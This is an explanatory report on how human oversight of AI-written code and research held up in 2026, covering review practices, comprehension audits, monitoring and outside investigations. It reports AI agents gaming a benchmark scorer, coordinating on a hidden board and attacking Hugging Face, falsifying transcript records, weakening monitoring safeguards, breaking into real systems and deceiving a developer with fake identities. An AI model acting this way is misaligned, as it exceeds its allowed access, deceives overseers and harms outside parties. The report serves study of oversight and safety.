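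A program can meet its specification and still be disastrous. Suppose a bank specifies that a transfer must leave the total amount of money unchanged and must not make any balance negative. Anna has £100, Ben has £50 and the programmer has nothing. If Anna sends Ben £30, the program should leave her with £70, Ben with £80 and the programmer with nothing. A program that instead moves all £150 to the programmer also meets both conditions, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does.

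The bank could add a condition that only the two named accounts may change, and only by the amount requested. The new condition stops this theft but does not require Anna's permission, so the program could still send Ben £30 that Anna never agreed to pay. Such a gap is much easier to notice in a two-line specification than in 10,000 lines of code. But missing conditions are still easy to overlook, and a hostile AI would have a reason to look for them. Before approving a specification, the bank could ask a second AI to write the most harmful program that satisfies it.

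Specifications also go out of date. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes that people judge a project's main decisions and the contracts between its parts, while machines check every change against them. This is looser than formal verification, because some of the checking is done by an AI agent following a procedure. Gholinejad supports the proposal with a simple model. If each change relies on *k* recorded facts and each fact has a probability *s* of being out of date, the share of changes that rest on at least one outdated fact is

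1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If each change relies on five facts, and each fact has a 5% chance of being outdated, about 23% of changes rely on outdated information. If AI makes 1,000 changes a day, that is about 226. Reviewers who can read 100 of the 1,000, and who catch 80% of the problems in those, would miss about 208. An automatic check of all 1,000 that caught 90% would miss about 23.

If no one has noticed that the record is out of date, the automatic check will approve a change that matches the old record. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that about half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that named locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist. Gholinejad has not measured whether the proposed system reduces errors.

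Written rules are also less exact than theorems. In Tau Ceti, a library of mathematics built by AI, only AIs review new code, and they follow a rubric that people write. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but an AI has to judge whether it is well organised and reusable, so that part of the review depends on the AI's ability.

Formal verification could still protect some of the tools that oversight depends on, including those a misaligned AI might sabotage while helping to write them. A company could require a proof that its monitoring software records every action, or that a confined program can never write to certain files. These requirements are precise enough to specify formally, but the confined model itself is harder to verify because nobody wrote it to a specification.

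## Reviewing AI-written code and research inside AI companies

Most code at AI companies has no formal proof, so a person or another AI has to review it. These companies are the closest real counterparts to OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and some of the people responsible for that code had largely stopped reading it.

### What the companies' figures measure

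In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, how important it was, or whether anybody read it. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' code would now need over 45 hours a day to read the same share of it at the same speed.

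Research has not sped up nearly as much as coding. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its staff's in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026. But even at equal quality, a company that writes 45 times as much code has about 45 times as many mistakes to find.

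Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models rated the work on an automation scale from the research group Epoch AI. On that scale, an AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person does not have to understand the work. The figure does not measure how closely supervisors checked the results before approving them.

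Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgement with that of its researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But BeInCrypto explains that the test used only moments just before the researcher took a wrong turn. It left out the occasions when the researcher chose well, so it can't show that Claude's judgement is better overall.

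OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents finished some of the remaining tasks with help. In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

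For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If most of those tasks were open-ended, the published rates overstate the agents' performance. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures and cautioned that researchers might also have changed what they delegated. When an agent finishes a task without intervention, someone may have reviewed the result and found no problems, or the result may not have been reviewed at all.

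People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model, and that high-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents write. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. An agent can write far more in eight hours than a person can, so three days of its work may take much longer than three days to check.

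The median researcher's agent use has since risen from just over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October, though more expensive models may explain part of the rise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September. If these measures are even roughly comparable, safety and alignment work that might improve oversight is growing much more slowly than the amount of agent work to oversee.

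### Who still reads the code

Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. Approval can mean anything from a line-by-line reading to a glance. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that staff manage groups of agents instead, as Hvylya reports. Bodkin and colleagues quote two others at OpenAI who go further. Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code. A researcher who posts as roon said that people still read the code a model generation or so earlier, but now had no real choice but to ask another copy of Astra to do it.

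These are individual remarks, and other teams may be more careful. But product managers and sales staff at OpenAI now submit code too, according to Every, and their code runs on the company's internal systems. Some of these employees presumably never knew how to review code.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described AI adoption as a series of steps. In July 2026 he placed Anthropic on step 3 and said it was pushing towards step 4. On step 3, automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents replace much of the routine checking, and people intervene only for exceptions. On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step requires anyone to verify that people understand the result.

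Outsiders can study public projects, though they can't count how many lines Anthropic's engineers read. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI software from 224 organisations on GitHub, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. They measured how often someone other than the author reviewed a change and how many comments reviewers left per thousand lines.

The share of changes that people reviewed held up fairly well, staying at about 80% for changes with no detectable AI use and typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detectable use. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. But by 2026 people reviewed less than 30% of the changes from 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, although some of those accounts may not have been using AI.

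Reviewers' comments fell from about four per thousand lines in early 2024 to about 1.4 by June 2026 on changes with detectable AI use and 1.8 on the others. Over the same period, the code that a typical regular contributor submitted each quarter grew from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. If people had reviewed all of it, that contributor would have received about 25 comments a quarter at the start and 25 to 32 at the end. Reviewers seem to have given roughly the same amount of feedback while the amount of code nearly tripled.

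Comments are an imperfect measure of attention because cleaner code needs fewer of them, but this is some of the best available evidence that human review does not grow with AI output. Besides catching bugs, review gives a second person a chance to learn how the code works, and without it the company may have nobody who knows. In earlier studies that Bodkin and colleagues cite, reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and software had fewer defects after release when its developers participated more in reviews.

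### What AI reviewers catch and what reaches people

AI reviewers are useful as a second check. TokenFeed, an anonymous news site, reports Anthropic's finding that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the issues that human reviewers missed. Suppose a project has 100 issues and people catch 80. Claude would find about seven of the other 20, leaving 13. The finding doesn't show how well Claude would do alone, because it leaves out issues that people catch and Claude would miss.

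Models can be biased toward their own work when they review it. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's research. The models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch did not test code review, where a reviewer can run the program and see whether it fails. The bias matters more when a reviewer has to judge which of two designs is clearer, or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. A company that let a model make those judgments could replace good human work with worse AI work without its automatic reviews showing a problem.

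OpenAI uses another kind of AI reviewer to monitor its own coding agents. By March 2026 it had reviewed tens of millions of sessions, according to AINews. It found every incident that employees had reported and others they had missed. Matching the employees is a weak test, since they can report only what they notice. Each of the most common problems, such as getting around restrictions or hiding uncertainty, affected less than 1% of the traffic. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local set-ups, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports.

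Small percentages of such large totals are still large numbers. Suppose the monitor reads 20 million sessions. If it misses a further 20,000 (0.1% of that number), nobody has checked those sessions. If it flags 1% of the sessions it reads, it produces 200,000 alerts, and a person spending five minutes on each would need more than eight working years to review them. The true alert rate may be far lower, but the example shows why a company would want AI to sort the alerts as well. OpenAI was doing this by October. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response.

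With this arrangement, people mostly see what AI flags as suspicious. IT Brief UK reports that in March OpenAI could not confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor missed in ordinary use. A company can estimate this by planting known misbehaviour or having people read a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm. OpenAI has since described tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current traffic.

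An agent can also interfere with the system that monitors it. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in an incident report of 20 October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. People therefore have especially strong reason to read changes to the monitoring system themselves.

### What delegation does to reviewers

People may rely on AI less than they did in Recchia and colleagues' experiments if they expect to answer for the result. In a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them and were less inclined to defer to automation. This is encouraging because a company can change who is accountable much more easily than it can change human psychology. But accountability will do little to help reviewers who want to check the work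 and no longer know how.

Delegation can erode that knowledge. In Shen and Tamkin's experiments, developers who had AI help learned less and were not significantly faster on average. The participants were learning something new, and experienced engineers may keep skills they already have. The danger for a company is greater among its newer staff, who might never learn to do the work they will later have to judge.

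Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. This saves researchers time and frees the experts who ran the sessions for other work. But researchers may learn less about the systems they depend on, and the experts hear less about recurring problems. An Anthropic employee quoted by Bodkin and colleagues described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

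### Testing whether staff understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose the comprehension audit, a kind of oral exam about work that a team has already approved. It checks whether the people responsible for the work understand it, whereas most audits of AI companies examine a model or a company's procedures. The work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models, and it can include hundreds of separate code changes.

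The required depth varies by topic:

| Topic | What staff have to explain | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Design | How the parts fit together and why the team chose them | Thorough |
| Code | What it does, how it can fail and how the team tested it | Thorough |
| Process | How the team made decisions and why it changed course | Thorough |
| Results | What the team found, how it got there and what looked odd | Good familiarity |
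| The model's inner workings | Why the model behaves as it does | No more than the field knows |

Someone on the team has to be able to answer each question about design, code and process, but no one person has to know everything. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert on an important system leaves, the others should have about two months to learn it, and should stop extending it if they haven't learned it by then.

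An audit proceeds in these steps:

1. Independent auditors with technical expertise learn the company's systems and follow its work from the inside.
2. They choose a piece of work, either at random or because of a warning sign such as a sudden rise in output.
3. They study the code, experiments and records without telling the team.
4. They call the team to a meeting at short notice, which lasts up to about 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.
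5. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the team can appeal.
6. After anything short of a pass, the team fills the gaps and the auditors check again.

A failure stops every release that depends on the work, including internal releases. An executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline. If a unit keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, because punishment would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

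Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team, in a scenario that Claude drafted and they edited. The team's program tries many training settings and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code in six weeks. Colleagues reviewed every change, and all the automatic tests passed. At the audit, the team's leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where, the team discovers that the program instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A model that crashed before its safety test would get an average safety score and might be selected as the best. Nobody knows whether this has happened, so the team fails the audit.

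The follow-up question revealed a gap that the review records had not shown. In a second example, an engineer reruns a test after an odd result and wrongly treats the second result as conclusive. The team still passes the audit because it knows what it did and can discuss the flaw when the auditor raises it. The audit tests whether a team understands its work, so others must catch bad judgement. It could also miss deliberate sabotage, since a team might explain a program well and still overlook a flaw that an AI had hidden in it.

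### What the audits would cost

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of at least 22 audits. If staff fail to understand a share *f* of the company's work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

This assumes that the audit always detects a lack of understanding when it is there. For 22 audits, the formula gives:

| Share of work that staff don't understand | Chance of finding at least one failure |
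|---|---|
| 25% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 20% |

The trial would therefore be good at detecting that a company's staff no longer understood much of its work. A perfect score would be less reassuring, because if staff did not understand one piece of work in twenty, all 22 audits would still pass about a third of the time. Auditors could improve their chances of finding such work by concentrating on work that looks risky, but they would then also need some random audits to estimate how common it is overall.

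Two auditors would need about three months, or 1,000 hours between them, for the 22 audits. If four employees attended a 90-minute meeting for each audit, the company's staff would spend 132 hours in meetings (22 × 4 × 1.5) and about 150 hours in total. Each audit would take roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. This is cheap for a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on AI for some of its researchers.

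But these figures leave out the largest burden on a company. Staff would have to work through the rest of the year to understand their work well enough to pass, and a failure could delay an important model. Engineers who approve far more code than they can follow would have to read more, simplify the design or produce less. The audits are meant to force that choice, so a company in a close race might weaken them. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that the strongest protection against this would be outside rules binding all the leading companies.

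No company has tried the audits yet. The proposed trial would not require the company to stop work if a team failed, and it is partly meant to test whether two auditors grade the same meeting alike at least 90% of the time. If almost every team passed, the reason might be that staff understand their work very well or that the questions are too easy. Good auditors are also scarce, because they need as much expertise as the people they question, and many people with that expertise already work for the companies they would audit.

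### Managers who cannot do the work

Managers have long overseen work they could not do themselves. A hospital director doesn't need to know how to perform heart surgery, and a building's owner usually can't check an engineer's calculations. They test the results, inspect a sample of the work, and hold people responsible for mistakes. If OpenAI's researchers now manage agents, perhaps they need good management skills more than the ability to read every line of code.

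This reply is right that requiring one person to understand everything a large company does would be absurd, but comprehension audits don't require that. It is also right that a manager of AI agents can read the logs they leave and have them repeat a task under slightly different conditions.

A hospital director who doubts a surgeon can ask another surgeon. Ordinary management works because somebody in the organisation, or at least in the profession, understands the work. Some laws require this expertise. Regulators test nuclear reactor operators, and European drug manufacturers need a qualified person to certify their products. As Bodkin and colleagues note, those rules cover systems based on well-understood principles. If nobody at an AI company still reads the code, a manager worried about it can only ask another model.

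A model also can't be penalised in the way a surgeon can, by losing a licence, a reputation or a job. The company can hold the employee who approved the model's work responsible, but this helps only if the employee could have spotted the problem. Otherwise, the employee becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they weren't given the means to control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

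Sampling is less reliable when every worker is a copy of the same model. Suppose each of 100 human programmers has a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. On average, one is dishonest, and the other 99 may notice and report it. If a company instead uses 100 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being dishonest, there is a 99% chance that every copy is honest and a 1% chance that they are all dishonest, which would leave no honest colleague to report the problem. Using identical copies can also help the company, because a fault found in one copy probably affects the others, and the company can fix them all at once.

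A company that withdraws a faulty model loses every copy of it, whereas a manager can dismiss one bad employee and keep the rest. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher in an OpenAI survey said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep their coding agents. Such dependence makes it harder, though not impossible, to stop a model on suspicion alone. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI withdrew a popular internal model for more testing after problems appeared, even though this slowed the company's own work.

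## What outside investigators found in 2026

Most of what the public knows about oversight inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In 2026, outsiders made their own checks on three occasions. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents. METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its own models, and six independent reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not do severe harm.

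### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

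The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They expected the scorer to check their records for signs of cheating, although OpenAI ran no such check. Their reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

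| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | Heavy use by agents causes an outage in an internal OpenAI system, and OpenAI starts a security investigation |
| 6–7 | OpenAI replaces the system, which erases the agents' earlier messages, and lets tests resume |
| 8 | Agents start communicating again |
| 11 | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face |
| 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators |
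| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |

OpenAI therefore had a warning a week before the attack. According to the research digest *AI Security and Loss of Control*, OpenAI responded by revoking credentials, fixing known weaknesses and removing the message board. Agents in the new tests were communicating again within about 20 hours. The victim eventually cut the agents off, but the attack had mostly died down by then. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process stopped so many agents on 12 July, but they don't know what it was. Over the next six days, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

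### Reconstructing what happened

OpenAI invited the three investigators to its offices for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them records of almost every agent that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The transcripts included the agents' full chains of thought.

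Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators instead relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

These AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large part of the data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, the analyst's account did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some analysts had lied to them. The researchers thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the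 errors, but no team of people could have done the work in six days.

The investigators could check some of the results themselves. To find out how complete their records were, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points, small enough to show that the records covered most of the activity.

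The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence by falsifying actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide their reasoning, which made the investigation much easier. Investigators may not have that advantage with later models, because written reasoning has become a less reliable guide.

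OpenAI limited the investigation to agreed questions about what the agents did and why. These left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some drafting decisions. Their report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but much less informative about why OpenAI's oversight did not stop them. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and test whether the planned remedies would work.

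### Similar incidents

Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built all the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet, while Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three cases. The fourth, from January, came to light in August when staff were gathering files for METR, so METR's involvement helped even before its review began.

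Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found no further cases as serious as the first four, but this result depends heavily on the filter, which excluded 98% of the transcripts.

The UK's AISI had a similar problem in its own tests, where it had deliberately given agents internet access. *AI Security and Loss of Control* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and in the worst case it used fake identities to try to deceive a real software developer. AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic studied the incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts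 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

### Carelessness and capability

Ordinary carelessness explains part of what went wrong, and Anthropic at first put most of the blame on it. In a letter to Congress, the company wrote that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later backed away from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor security and the models' behaviour, including their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

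| Incident | What ordinary care could have changed | What more capable AI added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, a shared system that did not keep agents apart, and a quick restart after a warning | Hundreds of agents worked together for days and left a record too long for people to read |
| Anthropic's four cases | A supposedly offline test that had internet access | Models broke into real systems, and a search of their records missed a case |
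| AISI's test | Open internet access with some safeguards switched off | An agent tried to deceive a real person over a series of steps |

A much weaker model would have done little damage in the same faulty tests, and proper isolation would have contained a stronger model. Carelessness and capability both contributed, but the same carelessness does more harm when the model is more capable. Suppose a company runs 10,000 hacking tests a year and sets up one in 1,000 incorrectly. If its model exploits 1% of these mistakes, the company can expect one incident every ten years. If a better model exploits half of them, the company can expect five a year. To get back to the old rate, it would have to reduce its mistakes to one in 50,000 tests.

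In these incidents, people mostly saw what the AI had done too late, and there was far too much of it to read. Once they saw the conduct, they could tell that it was wrong, and none of the incidents shows people failing to understand an AI's actions because it was too clever for them. The Hugging Face investigation shows that volume remains a problem even after the event, when experts have a company's help and know roughly what to look for.

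### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's second review dealt with a prediction rather than a past incident. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had previously called this risk "very low".

Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. The company is least confident about its safeguards against a model that is misaligned in every situation without anyone knowing, and considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

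In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

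A model that cannot do much harm is safe whether or not anyone can oversee it, but this kind of safety disappears as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned without anyone knowing, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough to cause one, the risk rises to one in 40, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. These numbers are illustrative, and the real increase could be larger because a more capable model would probably be better at getting past the safeguards.

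METR gave the same reason in October 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* cited "the limited capabilities of Opus 4", a much weaker model. The reason may have been sound both times, but each use requires new evidence that the newest model is still not capable enough. Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

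The reason already shows signs of weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, looked at the danger that AI might take over AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

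The reviews also arrive late. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events only up to 15 July. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grew by about three quarters between those dates. Anthropic had probably built better models by the time outsiders confirmed that the ones in the report were too limited to be very dangerous.

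Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have removed any part of the review or blocked its publication. It removed nothing, and its comments led to small changes that did not affect the conclusions. Anthropic had meanwhile offered METR much better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company announced on 15 October that six METR evaluators could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis. This answers the complaint about access more directly than the one about evidence, since Anthropic can let outsiders see everything it knows and still not know whether a model is misaligned.

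Better access would help most if people agreed on what to measure. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR researcher Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. If a model has learned in training to pass alignment tests, an outside auditor who repeats them will get the same reassuring result.

### DeepMind's safety case

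Safety cases are meant to make this kind of reasoning easier to check. A developer starts with a claim, such as that a model is safe enough for a particular use, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for doubts that, if correct, would change the conclusion. If the argument is well constructed, a reader can see which claim would have to be false for the system to be dangerous.

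Google DeepMind published such a case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Showing that one is missing is enough if both are necessary. But poor results on stealth tests are much less reassuring if an AI could do severe harm without being especially stealthy.

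The claim about stealth depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar supervision would need similar skill. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objected that DeepMind had assumed this without demonstrating it. DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked examples, case studies or data, and called the argument an "intuitive analogy".

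They also offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone around $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the ordinary checks missed the mistake even though nobody hid it.

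Knight Capital is an imperfect example because its loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe financial harm. Both events were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that a rare accident does not show that a saboteur could cause similar harm at will. But CrowdStrike alone refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A saboteur could also learn from past accidents which checks are weak, and an AI that writes most of a company's code would have many more opportunities than one employee.

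The comparison with employees also assumes that companies supervise AI about as closely as they supervise people, but some engineers at leading AI companies say they barely read the code their agents write. The reviewers could not tell what oversight DeepMind had in mind, because the safety case does not specify which teams would use the model or for what. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a single research group or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

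The reviewers also asked how long the safety case would remain valid. It relies on Gemini lacking certain abilities. Some of these, such as situational awareness, make an AI product more useful, so DeepMind is working to improve them. As with Anthropic's report, the company's success at its main business would gradually remove the reason for thinking its model safe. The reviewers recommend that a safety case specify which observations would invalidate it.

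The six reviewers had limited evidence. Each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, and they had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had relevant evidence that it did not publish. They also praised the safety case for being unusually explicit. Its explicitness let them find the unsupported assumption, which would have been harder to spot in a general assurance that the model was safe.

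### Whether oversight worked late or failed

Oversight arguably worked in 2026, but late. People discovered the agents' conduct, studied it and published what they found. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alarm. By the end of September, less than 12 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, METR's president had testified about the incidents before a Senate subcommittee (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Other industries have also learned from accidents, and an AI company would learn less if it hid its failures.

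The case that oversight failed rests on how people found and handled the incidents. OpenAI's first warning was an outage, and it resumed testing before it had a reliable way to keep the agents apart. Hugging Face had to protect itself. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents, and found it while preparing files for someone else. The published cases do not show what share of misconduct people catch, because nobody can count undetected incidents. Publication also often depended on the companies' consent.

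The evidence fits the second view better on prevention and the first view better on learning afterwards. Existing oversight did not stop agents from attacking real systems, but it left enough of a record for people to work out what happened and change their methods. How reassuring this is depends on whether the damage can be repaired. Hugging Face could revoke its stolen credentials two days after the main attack began. If an AI did permanent harm, a thorough investigation six weeks later would be too late to help the people affected.

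## Proposals to hold AI development to the pace of oversight

If people cannot improve oversight fast enough, they can slow AI development instead. By the end of 2026, the heads of several AI companies and the British prime minister supported some version of this idea, but they disagreed about what should trigger a delay and who should enforce it.

### The British institute's letter

On 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They believed this but were "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

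Some of their evidence came from tests of hacking skills. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that AISI had found that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 5.3-fold if it doubles every five. The directors also pointed to companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, which they thought had brought recursive self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months".

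De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This does not mean the techniques will fail. The lack of evidence is a reason to stop if a company must show that its next model is safe before continuing, but not if the company may continue until somebody shows that the model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which accompanied the letter, acknowledges that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

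Burnham released the letter the next day and called for international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
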